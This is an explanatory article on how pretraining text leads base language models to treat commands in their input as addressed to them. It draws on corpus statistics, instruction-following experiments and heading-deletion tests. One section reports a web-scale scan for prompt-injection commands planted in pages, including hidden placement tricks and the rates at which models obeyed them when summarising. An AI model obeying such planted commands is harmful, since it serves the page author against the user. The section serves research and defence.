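# How pretraining text teaches language models to treat commands as addressed to them

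## What does a pretrained model learn from a command on a page?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every word that might come next. Chatbots and AI agents run on such models, and their users expect a request for a recipe to produce a recipe. But most of what a model learns comes from text that was largely meant for somebody else. Cookbook writers tell cooks to preheat the oven, examiners tell candidates to show their working, forum members ask one another for help, and characters in novels order other characters about. The addressee of such a command, the person or system its writer meant it for, is hardly ever a language model.

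Models trained on this material nonetheless learn to act on commands in their input. Most of their usefulness depends on that habit, but it also exposes them to prompt injection, in which someone plants a command in a web page or email that the user only wanted the model to read, and the model follows it.

### From prediction to chatbots

Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model learns a conditional distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, defines a language model as this distribution. At every position in a training document, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training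 reduces the loss through small adjustments to the network. To produce text, a program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the input and runs the model again.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and a model that has had only pretraining is called a base model. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a base model's function, in terms they admit are crude, as answering which tokens are most likely to come next in a sequence drawn from the same distribution as the public text of the internet. Nothing in that objective rewards obedience. When a request appears on a training page, the model lowers its loss by predicting whatever text follows, whether that is a recipe or a cookie notice.

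Many developers now add a shorter stage, called midtraining, late in pretraining. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) uses it for any phase between general pretraining and the final tuning. This phase usually mixes general web text with more specialised data, such as code, mathematics, and instructions paired with answers. The model is still trained to predict the next token (*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, 2025). A base model may therefore already have seen many requests followed by compliant answers, so anyone who finds that it answers requests has to check whether it learned to do so from this data.

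In instruction tuning, which follows pretraining, developers collect pairs of an instruction and a desired response, and adjust the model to minimise the average of −log p(response | instruction). Unlike in pretraining, the loss is computed only on the response. Further stages usually follow, in which the model learns to prefer the better of two candidate answers.

Developers mark where an instruction ends and a response begins with role labels, special tokens that show whether a passage comes from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, cites comparisons of base and chat models which suggest that much of what chat tuning adds to a network is concentrated at these tokens. A base model has no such labels. *Story Imprinting* (2026) had to put a few sample exchanges before the input to get DeepSeek-V3.1 Base to act as an assistant.

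### Three ways to go on from a request

Suppose the input to a base model consists of the line "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". The example comes from Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, who use it to separate an instruction from a pattern. At least three kinds of continuation make sense:

- Continue the page. The next line is "Give me a recipe for cake", because the text looks like a list of requests.
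- Narrate. The next words are "she told the waiter, who pretended not to hear", because the text looks like a story.
- Carry the request out. The next line lists mascarpone, eggs, coffee and sponge fingers.

All three are competent predictions of how the text continues, though someone who wanted a recipe will see the list and the story as failures.

Recent, capable models can also continue the page when the role labels are missing. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, a chat model extensively trained to answer requests, the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without those labels. Instead of writing a poem, the model closed the quotation mark and went on with the technical settings of a Jupyter notebook, a file format that mixes code and prose, as though the request were a string stored in someone's file.

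Here, a model "treats a command as addressed to it" to the degree that it puts probability on carrying the command out. For a given input, this is the total probability of all the continuations that comply. The definition covers only behaviour and does not imply that the model notices anyone speaking to it or experiences anything.

The line between narrating a response to a command and complying with it is blurry. A story in which a waiter recites a usable recipe does both, and a three-word recipe complies, but badly. Hewitt and colleagues concede that responses lie on a spectrum with no single boundary, so they measure how often another language model, acting as judge, rates a model's answers above those of an instruction-tuned counterpart. They also use greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, so their test registers an answer only where answering is locally the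 top choice. A model that puts a fifth of its probability on complying may therefore look exactly like one that never would.

### Weighing the possible sources

Why should a model trained on prediction put any probability on complying at all? Because in some places on the web, requests get answers. The bare line about tiramisu could have come from several kinds of place, and a good predictor has to hedge among them:

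p(next | text) = Σ p(source | text) × p(next | source, text)

The sum runs over possible sources. The first factor is the weight on a source, given the text so far. The second is the chance of a particular continuation if the text came from that source. The figures in the table are invented to show the arithmetic, and "answer" means the next passage supplies the recipe.

| Possible source of the line | Weight | Chance of an answer | Product | Weight under a forum heading | Product |
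|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum request | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.85 | 0.595 |
| List of prompts | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Quoted line | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.230 | 1.00 | 0.601 |

With no context, the model assigns a probability of 0.23 to an answer. If a heading from a cookery forum appears above the same command, that probability rises to about 0.60. The chance of an answer within each source stays the same, but the weights on the sources change. The heading has changed the model's implicit estimate of who is speaking to whom, which can be called its addressee inference. This estimate shows only in what the model predicts next.

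By Bayes' rule, to move the odds between forum and prompt list from 0.3 : 0.5 to 0.85 : 0.05, the heading has to be about 28 times as likely above a forum request as above a list of prompts. The same rule applies to the model's own output, so one early token can settle which kind of page the model goes on writing. Suppose there is no heading and sampling happens to produce the start of an answer. The weight on the forum then rises from 0.30 to 0.21/0.23, or about 0.91, and the model continues as if the page had been a forum all along. If sampling produces something other than an answer, the forum's weight drops to about 0.12.

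Context that only reweights these three sources can never raise the chance of an answer above 0.70, the figure for the source where answers are most common. To go higher, training has to add a source in which answers nearly always come or change what the model predicts within an existing one. Instruction tuning can be seen as doing this, since the assistant answers whatever the page looks like. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) writes the same mixture as an integral over unstated authors and describes tuning as making the speaker's personality largely independent of the context.

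Does a real network come anywhere near this calculation? Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, show why successful training pushes it there. Let Q(c) be the share of source c in the corpus, and Q_c(w) the probability that this source produces the text w. Over the whole corpus, the probability of token x after text w is then

Σ Q(c) Q_c(wx) / Σ Q(c) Q_c(w)

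and since Q_c(wx) equals Q_c(w) times the chance of x given w within that source, the ratio rearranges into the mixture formula, with Q(c) Q_c(w) / Σ Q(c) Q_c(w) as the weight. The loss reaches its minimum only when the model's predictions match this ratio. Any architecture that gets close to the minimum must therefore behave as if it were working out which source it is reading. Riechers and colleagues checked the argument on small transformers trained on synthetic sequences, where they could compute the right curve in advance, and the loss at successive positions settled towards it.

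One of Riechers and colleagues' toy corpora consists of sequences of coin flips, each from a coin with a different bias. When a network trained on many coins is given flips from a fair one, its predictions get worse before they get better, because the first flip, heads or tails, is evidence for a biased coin. A bare command similarly gives a model only a few words of evidence, so its weights on the possible sources stay close to their shares of the corpus, and the little evidence it has may be misleading. Riechers and colleagues also show that performance on any one source depends on all the other sources in training. A developer who adds a million lists of prompts to the corpus therefore changes how the model responds to a forum request, even if the forum pages stay the same.

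The argument applies only to text resembling the training data, and it establishes what a well-trained model predicts but not how the network computes the prediction. The analyst chooses the sources in the sum, and the identity holds whether the corpus is sorted by website, author, genre or task. The argument therefore does not show whether the network contains anything that corresponds to a speaker, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

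### Imitated authors or general mappings?

On one account, a base model imitates many authors. Andreas argues that a model predicting the next word sometimes infers approximate beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that these inferred states then influence what it generates. The demonstration uses a toy encyclopedia written by three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and no byline. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles, then fitted a linear classifier to its internal state at the fifth token. The classifier identified the author's type 98% of the time. When Andreas set the internal state to the average for type A articles, the network produced type A propositions 89% of the time.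 So the network had learned a usable representation of the author from text without author labels.

Shanahan and colleagues give a more cautious version. They describe a dialogue system built on a base model as role-playing, and as maintaining a distribution of characters that fit the conversation so far. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the system is asked to think of an object. If the user regenerates the reveal several times, the system may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. It never settled on one object, and it likewise never settles on one speaker. They expressly take no position on whether the network represents these characters internally. Inferring traits that persist across a speaker's documents helps a model predict that speaker's text, but *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) presents the idea that pretraining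 teaches models to simulate personas only as a hypothesis.

On the rival account, which needs no speaker, pretraining teaches general mappings from inputs to outputs, such as country to capital or request to response, and a command works by triggering one of them. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that such mappings exist inside networks. It found that a small number of attention heads, the components that move information from one position in a text to another, carry a compact vector representing a task demonstrated by examples in the prompt. Inserting this vector into an unrelated passage makes the model perform the task there.

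Hewitt and colleagues provide the evidence closest to the tiramisu case. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on about a thousand good responses with the instructions deleted, so the tuning could not teach the model which response belongs to which instruction. The resulting model won 43.3% of comparisons against a normally tuned model, compared with 2.4% for the base model; 50% would be parity. They infer that the model may already have learned the mapping from instructions to responses in pretraining. The base model also ranked the right response to an instruction above a good response to a different instruction about 80% of the time, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned model did. This work suggests that one might explain much of the models' behavior without assuming that they represent the speaker, though none of it sets out to show that they lack such a representation.

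The two accounts come apart over what should happen when the words of a command stay fixed:

| | Imitator of authors | General mappings |
|---|---|---|
| Same command, new cues about who is addressing whom | Chance of compliance moves a lot | Little change, unless the cues alter the format |
| Inside the network | Information about speaker and addressee, which changes compliance when edited | A task signal that works even where nobody is asking for anything |
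| Typical failure | Misjudging what kind of page this is | Responding to anything shaped like a request |

The results so far do not decisively support either camp's predictions. In the most striking result in Hewitt and colleagues' paper, three hand-written rules were enough to raise the base model's win rate to 24.4%. The rules raise the chance of stopping as the response gets longer, shift the probabilities of 15 particular tokens, and penalise repetition. In a plain-language post, also titled *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt explains that one of the penalised tokens is the bracket that begins a role label, and that the penalty stops the model from repeating the prompt's format. In terms of the mixture, this rule suppresses the continuations that a list of prompts would produce and leaves those that a forum would produce. The result is therefore weaker evidence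 for general mappings than it first appears, even though no rule mentions a speaker.

The imitator account can also explain the ranking result. If a list of prompts hardly ever contains an answer, it adds almost nothing to the probability of either the right response or the wrong one, so comparing the two reflects only the sources where people do answer. A model can therefore rank responses very well and still rarely give one, as Hewitt and colleagues found.

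The imitator account also leaves out the addressee. Each article in Andreas's encyclopedia has a single author. A model imitating someone who has just typed "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" should produce what that person would type next, perhaps a request for cake or "thanks in advance". To supply the recipe, the model has to predict that the writer changes, so the hidden variable has to include the author, the kind of exchange, whether anyone replies, and who that is. Andreas allows that models may represent other agents mentioned in a text, but the encyclopedia experiment does not test this, and Andreas stresses that the evidence from real models covers only narrow aspects of belief and intention.

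*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) complicates the rival account in turn. It compares task vectors extracted from prompts that state the task as an instruction with vectors from prompts that show examples. The two kinds of prompt relied on mostly different attention heads. In the Llama-3.1-8B models, only four of the top 20 heads for each kind were the same. Vectors from examples worked in base models, while vectors from instructions worked far better after post-training. But an instruction vector from a post-trained model could steer a base model. It seems that the base model can already perform the task when given the vector, but is worse at deriving the vector from an instruction alone. This difference would be hard to explain if pretraining had taught the model one general mapping from commands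 to compliance.

The two accounts may be closer than they look. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) treats a persona as one kind of hidden task, and what that persona would say as samples from it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) similarly describes context as changing how much weight a model gives to hidden concepts, including personas. If so, the mixture formula fits both accounts, and they differ only on which hidden variable the network tracks when it processes a command. The answer affects how to defend against prompt injection. If compliance depends on the model's estimate of who is speaking, telling it where a passage comes from should change those weights and therefore its behaviour. If compliance instead comes from a mapping triggered by anything that resembles a request,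 labelling the source will do little until the model has also been trained to let the label override the request.

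## What commands does web text contain, and whom do they address?

The tiramisu example used made-up weights and chances of an answer. Researchers have measured the mix of text types in several large corpora, but nobody seems to have counted the commands in them.

### Who should act, and what comes next

The examples below are made up. The last column gives the continuation that would usually lower a model's loss.

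| Kind of text | Example | Addressee | Likely continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe or manual | "Fold in the egg whites." | Anyone following the recipe | The next step |
| Forum request | "Can someone post the wiring diagram for this boiler?" | Other members | A reply, helpful or otherwise |
| Exam paper | "Explain why ice floats. (3 marks)" | The candidate | The next question, or a model answer |
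| Advertisement | "Order today and save 20%." | Any shopper | A price, or more praise for the product |
| Code comment | "# remove duplicate names" | Another programmer | Code that removes them |
| Fiction | "Open the gate," said the captain. | Another character | Narration of what that character did |
| News | The mayor told residents to boil their water. | The residents | More reporting |

Many of these commands call for actions that text cannot perform, such as folding in egg whites or paying at a checkout. The text that follows is written as if the reader has done them. A model that predicts recipes well has learned to continue the instructions in the voice of whoever was giving them.

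Training text shows compliance only when a command asks for text and somebody supplies it later in the same document. Forum threads often meet both conditions, as do exam papers with worked solutions and code with comments. Fiction occasionally does too, as when a character says "Read me the letter" and the letter follows. More often the narrator describes the character given the order obeying or refusing, and the model learns to respond to an order with a third-person sentence.

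In code and worked solutions, one person often writes both the request and the answer. A programmer who types "remove duplicate names" above a loop is describing what the loop does. Similarly, a company writes both the questions and the answers on its FAQ page. Such text avoids a difficulty for the view that base models imitate authors, because the model doesn't have to predict a change of writer. But it fits equally well with the view that models learn general mappings from requests to results, because the result follows the request whoever is writing.

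### The mix of text types

HPLT v2, a corpus of pages from the Internet Archive and Common Crawl, includes a register label for each document. A register is a kind of text defined by its situation of use. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model on each register. Their paper, *Register Always Matters*, gives approximate token counts for the deduplicated English part of the corpus.

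| Register | Typical contents | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 695 |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 |
| Opinion | Opinionated texts, sermons | 416 |
| Interactive discussion | Discussion forums | 314 |
| Machine translation | Automatically translated pages | 306 |
| How-to instructions | Recipes, instructions | 100 |
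| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 32 |
| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 20 |

Forums contain about three times as much text as how-to pages, and commercial pages contain four times as much. The labels come from an automatic classifier that can give a document several registers or none, so the rows do not add up to the size of the corpus. The labels are also rough. Myntti and colleagues list 781 billion tokens for descriptions of a thing or person, which is more than they list for informational description, the category that is supposed to include them.

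In a second survey, *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl into 24 formats, giving each page exactly one label. They had a large language model label a sample of pages, then trained a small classifier to copy its labels. On the 79% of test pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the small one agreed with it about 92% of the time.

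Wettig and colleagues also worked out how two popular quality filters change the mix of formats. FineWeb-Edu scores pages on educational value, and DCLM-fasttext scores them on resemblance to a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations. Both keep the highest-scoring pages. The figures are percentages of the corpus for the ten formats most relevant here.

| Format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
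|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Product page | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| News article | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comment section or discussion forum | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Tutorial, including recipes | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Customer support | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Documentation, including source code | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
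| Frequently asked questions | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The two surveys roughly agree. If we ignore overlaps in HPLT and divide each register by the sum of all nine, how-to text makes up 3.5% and discussion 11%. Wettig and colleagues report 3.6% for tutorials and 9.1% for the two kinds of forum combined.

Q&A forums and FAQ pages make up only 1.2% of the unfiltered text, though that is still 2.4 billion tokens in this fairly small corpus. DCLM-fasttext nearly triples their share, to 3.5%. With comment sections included, the conversational share is 9.5% before filtering. FineWeb-Edu cuts it to 6.1%, while DCLM-fasttext raises it to 15.9%. These shares serve as Q(c) in the mixture formula, so a developer who picks a filter for its benchmark scores also changes, probably unintentionally, how likely a model is to treat an unexplained request as the start of a conversation.

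Sorting pages by topic would not reveal any of this, because pages on the same topic can have different formats. A recipe and a request for a recipe, for example, are both about food. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are almost independent, with a normalised mutual information of about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means complete independence. When they grouped pages automatically by the similarity of their content, the groups followed topic much more closely than format.

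Wettig and colleagues' scheme also labels each page by its most prominent format, so a news article counts only as a news article even if it ends with an invitation to subscribe and forty reader comments. The format shares therefore show where to expect each kind of command, but not how many there are.

### Counting the commands themselves

The closest thing to a direct count of commands comes from collections much smaller than web corpora. *A Supervised Approach To The Interpretation Of Imperative To-Do Lists* (2018) cites a random sample of 700 *Wall Street Journal* utterances, of which seven contained an imperative. Imperatives are much more common in how-to guides. *Beyond The Wall Street Journal* (2019), which compares how genres signal their structure, identifies imperative clauses as a distinct feature of that genre.

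Counting grammatical imperatives would be a poor way to count commands, because writers use some imperatives only to direct the reader's attention. In *The special position of fragments and imperatives in polished prose*, Cappelle (2025) studies editorials in *The Economist*, where a writer will say "Take spending cuts as an example" and then discuss the example for the reader.

Many commands, however, are not imperatives. The to-do list paper cites an analysis of what people said to an entertainment assistant, in which at most 31% of utterances began with an imperative verb, even though the assistant was built to take orders. *MASSIVE* (2022), a dataset of a million requests to voice assistants, gives the example of a user who says "it's cold in here" and expects the heating to come on, though the same words would be small talk on a weather forum.

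*MASSIVE* also compares its requests to machines, which are mostly questions and commands, with newspapers, film scripts and Wikipedia, which contain a high proportion of statements. The typical chatbot input is therefore unusual text for a pretraining corpus.

An annotator could make a reasonable estimate by hand using the GUM corpus from Georgetown University, which contains English texts of 16 types, including how-to guides, forum discussions, fiction, textbooks and courtroom transcripts. The annotator would mark every command with its addressee and with what follows it, then weight the results by the shares that Wettig and colleagues report. The estimate would be crude, since GUM has no advertisements or product pages, but it would replace guesswork about most of the table of addressees.

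### Commands that do address AI systems

A few web pages now contain commands for language models. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion URLs, about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They reviewed the 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 commands on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to only 285 of nearly 25 million hosts.

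Site operators wrote 81% of these commands. Another 18% were in material that platforms host for others, such as job advertisements, and the remaining 2% were in users' comments.

Khodayari and colleagues then added pages from two services that scan the internet for connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 commands. They sorted these by purpose, allowing more than one purpose per command:

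- 8,894 try to disrupt the system that reads them, mostly by getting it to produce junk.
- 4,093 try to stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material.
- 3,096 try to expose bots, for instance by getting an AI to give itself away in a reply.
- 2,632 try to override the system's instructions for no clear purpose.
- 1,521 promote a product, a website or a job candidate.
- 13 try to extract secrets.

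The wording is repetitive, and 54 templates account for 95% of the total. Many of the commands are fairly old. Among the Common Crawl pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained a command at that time, so corpora from late 2024 are likely to include some.

All these figures are lower bounds because the search relied on known phrases. It would miss most commands in other languages and any with unfamiliar wording. For example, it could easily miss a polite note asking AI readers to cite the page correctly.

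Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar scan of Common Crawl that used pattern matching, a language model and human reviewers to narrow down the candidates. The scan found pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, attempts at search promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away, and malicious commands to steal data or destroy files. Google reports a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026, but gives no counts for any category.

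Both scans turned up text that merely discusses prompt injection. Google reports that a naive search returns mostly research papers, blog posts and security articles, and Khodayari and colleagues rejected more than half of their matches. Such commands are therefore hard to filter out by their wording. They will also often appear in unfiltered web training data as quoted examples, followed by a paragraph of explanation.

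### What text extraction removes

Few of the commands written for AI systems are visible to a person reading the page. About 70% of the 15,387 were in parts that a browser does not display, such as comments in the page's source code, metadata, and the headers a server sends with the page. Most of these probably never reach a pretraining corpus, because developers usually extract the main text of a page and discard the rest. Sites hid another 2,703 in the body of the page, using tricks such as tiny type or text that matches the background. An extractor that ignores size and colour would keep those, and they would look like any other sentence in the extracted text.

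Khodayari and colleagues tested how converting web pages to plain text affects whether trained models follow commands planted in those pages. They took 100 of the commands, gave the pages containing them to 13 models in four forms, and asked for a summary. The models followed the planted command in 3.9% of trials with plain text, 1.1% with the page's HTML code, 1.1% with a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2% with the raw server response. For small models given plain text, the rate reached 8%.

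Some of that difference has causes other than cues about the addressee. The HTML and raw versions were often too long for the models, and 20% of the HTML trials and 26% of the raw trials ended in errors. The snapshot had an error rate of 3.5%, so it is a fairer comparison with plain text. Stripping a page to plain text also deletes comments and headers, which presumably removed some of the 100 commands before the text reached the model. The compliance rate among the remaining commands would be higher than 3.9%.

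The same process also strips ordinary pages of information about who is speaking. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) traces how the makers of the big corpora chose their extraction tools, mostly for speed or for the amount of usable text they produced. C4, an influential early corpus, kept only lines that end with a full stop or similar punctuation, which removed menus and buttons but also headings.

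C4's rule would also delete most usernames. Suppose a forum page shows the name "marta_k" on the line above her question about a boiler, and "old_sparky" on the line above his answer. The rule deletes both names and keeps the question and answer, which then read like one person thinking aloud. The line breaks may hint at a change of speaker, but they could equally separate two paragraphs of the same post.

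The signs that a passage is a quotation can also disappear. Many sites show a quoted post in a shaded box or with an indent instead of quotation marks, and a plain-text version loses this formatting. In Markdown, a formatting notation, ">" at the start of a line marks a quotation. The developers of Llama 3 removed all Markdown markers from their web text after finding that they hurt performance, which would include the ">". If a forum member quoted an order to mock it, the order then looks like the member's own. No published study seems to measure how often extraction loses usernames or quotation marks, though Freeburg has measured something close to it.

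### Freeburg's census and deletion test

Freeburg studies what happens to headings. A short line that marks a boundary, such as a chapter title, is an "announcement", and its "notation" is the way the file records it, for instance with a Markdown sign in front or as a bare line. To compare corpora, Freeburg cuts their documents into windows of W tokens and computes

S(W) = windows with no structural markup / all windows

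where markup means heading signs, list markers, horizontal rules and quotation prefixes. A score of 1 means that no window contains any. The census covers thirteen public corpora.

| Corpus | Source | Median document (tokens) | Documents with any markup | S(8,192) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Web | 244 | 4.0% | 0.889 |
| Dolma, web part | Web | 426 | 2.9% | 0.823 |
| RedPajama v2 | Web | 555 | 5.7% | 0.706 |
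| FineWeb | Web | 388 | 21.5% | 0.603 |
| Nemotron-CC | Web | 328 | 10.7% | 0.568 |
| DCLM | Web | 614 | 27.2% | 0.505 |
| The Pile | Mostly web | 390 | 15.1% | 0.301 |
| Dolma, books part | Books | 77,297 | 33.0% | 0.866 |
| Pre-1929 books | Scanned books | 135,399 | 92.5% | 0.413 |
| FinePDFs | PDFs | 1,230 | 56.5% | 0.522 |
| Dolma 3, olmOCR part | PDFs | 5,056 | 74.0% | 0.153 |
| UK parliamentary debates | Transcripts | 45,251 | 23.6% | 0.930 |
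| YouTube | Transcripts | 1,779 | 0.1% | 0.996 |

Hardly any documents in C4 carry markup, while three quarters of those in the PDF part of Dolma 3 do, because a vision model converted the PDFs and wrote their structure out in Markdown. So two developers who both say they trained on "documents" may have given their models quite different evidence about where one part of a text stops and another starts.

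The individual scores are less reliable than the overall pattern. Documents shorter than 8,192 tokens contribute no windows, so for web corpora the last column describes only a few unusually long pages. When Freeburg re-measured C4, the sample contained only 23 such windows. Seven of the thirteen rows come from an earlier run that nobody can reproduce because it saved no record of its samples. When the PDF part of Dolma 3 was re-measured, its score rose from 0.153 to between 0.271 and 0.296, which is still the lowest in the census.

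Freeburg then tested whether base models use announcements when processing text. The test used 21 novels and works of argument in up to three versions: one with Markdown headings, one with the same headings as bare lines, and one with no headings. Only 12 works have a version without headings, because their headings are pure labels, such as "CHAPTER IV", that can be deleted without losing real content. The models had to predict passages of ordinary prose that were identical in every version, so any difference in loss came from the earlier text.

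Deleting the headings made the prose harder to predict for all five models. Loss is given in thousandths of a nat per byte of text, where a nat is the unit of loss under the natural logarithm.

| Base model | Parameters (billions) | Rise in loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | 0.466 | 0.159 to 0.770 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 | 0.223 | 0.017 to 0.436 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.0 | 0.571 | 0.195 to 1.011 |
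| Olmo-3 7B | 7.3 | 0.578 | 0.288 to 0.849 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.2 | 0.459 | 0.123 to 0.883 |

These effects are small. The test passages were around 1,500 bytes long, so for the smallest model the rise adds up to about 0.7 nats, enough to halve the probability it gives to the whole passage. Giving the same model about 7,000 more tokens of earlier text improved its predictions by 24 thousandths of a nat per byte, some fifty times as much. Changing the headings from Markdown to bare lines made no detectable difference to how much any of the five models gained from that extra text. The models seem to respond to the presence of the line rather than its markup. A sixth model, from a third developer, showed the same loss when the headings were removed.

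Removing a chapter heading hurts a model's predictions most in the text just after it. Freeburg ran Qwen3-1.7B over the whole of *Moby-Dick* and found that loss rose by 33.5 thousandths of a nat per byte in the first 16 tokens of a chapter, by 8.5 in the next 48, and by no measurable amount beyond about a thousand tokens. A second book gave a curve of the same shape. Only one of the four larger models showed any sign of using earlier text to make up for a missing heading, and only barely. Two base models also failed to put headings back when they continued the stripped text with ordinary random sampling. The detector flagged one heading in 62 attempts, but it was a numbered endnote.

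Freeburg does not apply this to commands. Like a chapter heading, a username is a short line on its own that marks a change, and what follows a request depends heavily on whether somebody new has started writing. Losing the username should therefore hurt a model's performance at least as much as losing "CHAPTER IV". The typical web document in the census is only a few hundred tokens long, so a whole reply could fall within the stretch where a missing heading does harm. But the first words of a reply, such as "thanks for posting" or "have you tried", often identify it as one, so a model may not need the username. An experiment could test this with few resources, using forum threads in place of novels, with the usernames marked, bare or deleted.

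## Do models follow commands before any fine-tuning?

Early base models often failed to follow commands. OpenAI released GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter base model, in 2020. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked it in French for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece, and it continued with three more requests for stories, also in French. When they asked what one of the lists in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options without choosing one. Fortune (2022) described the same behavior, in which a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might lead only to similar requests about climate change and the big bang.

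Each of these continuations would fit on some kind of page. The French one reads like a list of writing prompts, and the four options read like part of an exam paper. A third prompt was the question of why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 wrote a new question about socks and answered that one, a pattern that might appear on a question-and-answer page.

The examples do not show how often GPT-3 did this. Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompts to illustrate the behaviour but did not select among the outputs. They note that GPT-3 answers the question about the code roughly half the time.

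Contractors who compared outputs preferred InstructGPT, the fine-tuned version of GPT-3, to GPT-3 itself in 85% of cases. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt began with a few worked examples, so GPT-3 had done worse partly because nothing in its prompt showed that requests there get answers. But people also prefer a response for its accuracy or tone, so neither figure measures how often GPT-3 replied to the request.

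### Training on responses alone

By 2024 researchers were asking how little training a base model needs to start answering instructions. Besides Llama-2-7B, Hewitt and colleagues tested OLMo-7B, whose developers had not intentionally included instruction data in its pretraining. Each prompt placed the instruction after a user label and ended with an assistant label. Untuned OLMo-7B won 4.7% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned counterpart. Hewitt and colleagues found that base models' outputs usually have win rates in the low single digits on this test, while reasonable responses usually have win rates above 10%.

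Response-only training, which kept these labels and left the instruction blank, raised OLMo-7B's win rate to 43.7%, about the same as Llama's. Hewitt and colleagues estimated that slightly under 10% of the responses start by restating the question, which would reintroduce the pairing of instructions with responses. After they removed most of these restatements, OLMo-7B's win rate was still 43.3%. Replacing the labels with meaningless ones, such as A and B, did not change their conclusions either.

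The blanked examples still teach the model something about who speaks next, because each one shows a complete, helpful answer after the second label and then ends. A base model might otherwise continue the text as a list of requests or a forum thread, but a thousand examples train it to put an answer there. The model's ability to match an answer to a particular instruction has to come from pretraining.

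### The response-ranking test

To check whether base models have that connection, Hewitt and colleagues drew two instruction-response pairs at random and asked whether

p(response | instruction) > p(response′ | instruction)

where response′ is the good response to the other instruction. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 80.4% | 77.4% |
| OLMo-7B | 74.5% | 74.3% |

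Tuning raised the win rates enormously and left these scores where they were. If we assume that such a response only ever appears as a reply, its probability splits into two factors:

p(response | instruction) = p(reply | instruction) × p(response | reply, instruction)

The first factor, the probability that the text continues with a reply at all, is the same on both sides of the inequality, so it cancels. Suppose a base model gives a reply a probability of 0.02 and more requests a probability of 0.98. If it also assigns a higher probability to a tiramisu recipe than to a cover letter as the reply, it passes the test, but it will still fail to answer 98 times in 100. Tuning that raises the 0.02 to 0.98 multiplies the probability of both responses by 49 and leaves their order unchanged.

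The test may not even measure knowledge of replies cleanly. The wrong response comes from a random other instruction, usually on a different subject, so the right response has the advantage of being on topic. After "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", a history of tiramisu would probably also outrank a cover letter, although it isn't a recipe. A harder version would compare the right response with a passage on the same subject that does not carry out the instruction. The formula also compares the probabilities of whole responses, and every extra token lowers a response's probability. A short wrong response can therefore beat a long right one, which probably pulls the scores down towards 50%.

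### One task, or three rules

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether the training has to show the model what good answers look like in general. They trained models on instruction-response pairs from a single narrow task, whose responses would be bad answers to almost anything else. The table gives win rates against the instruction-tuned version of each model.

| Training data | Input | Output | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
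|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python (374 pairs) | Short request for code | Code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School maths (1,000) | Word problem | Worked solution | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poetry (571) | "Write a poem called" and a title | The poem | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes (1,000) | "Recipe for" and a dish | Ingredients and steps | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess (1,000) | The two players' ratings | The moves of a game | 2.1% | 6.3% |

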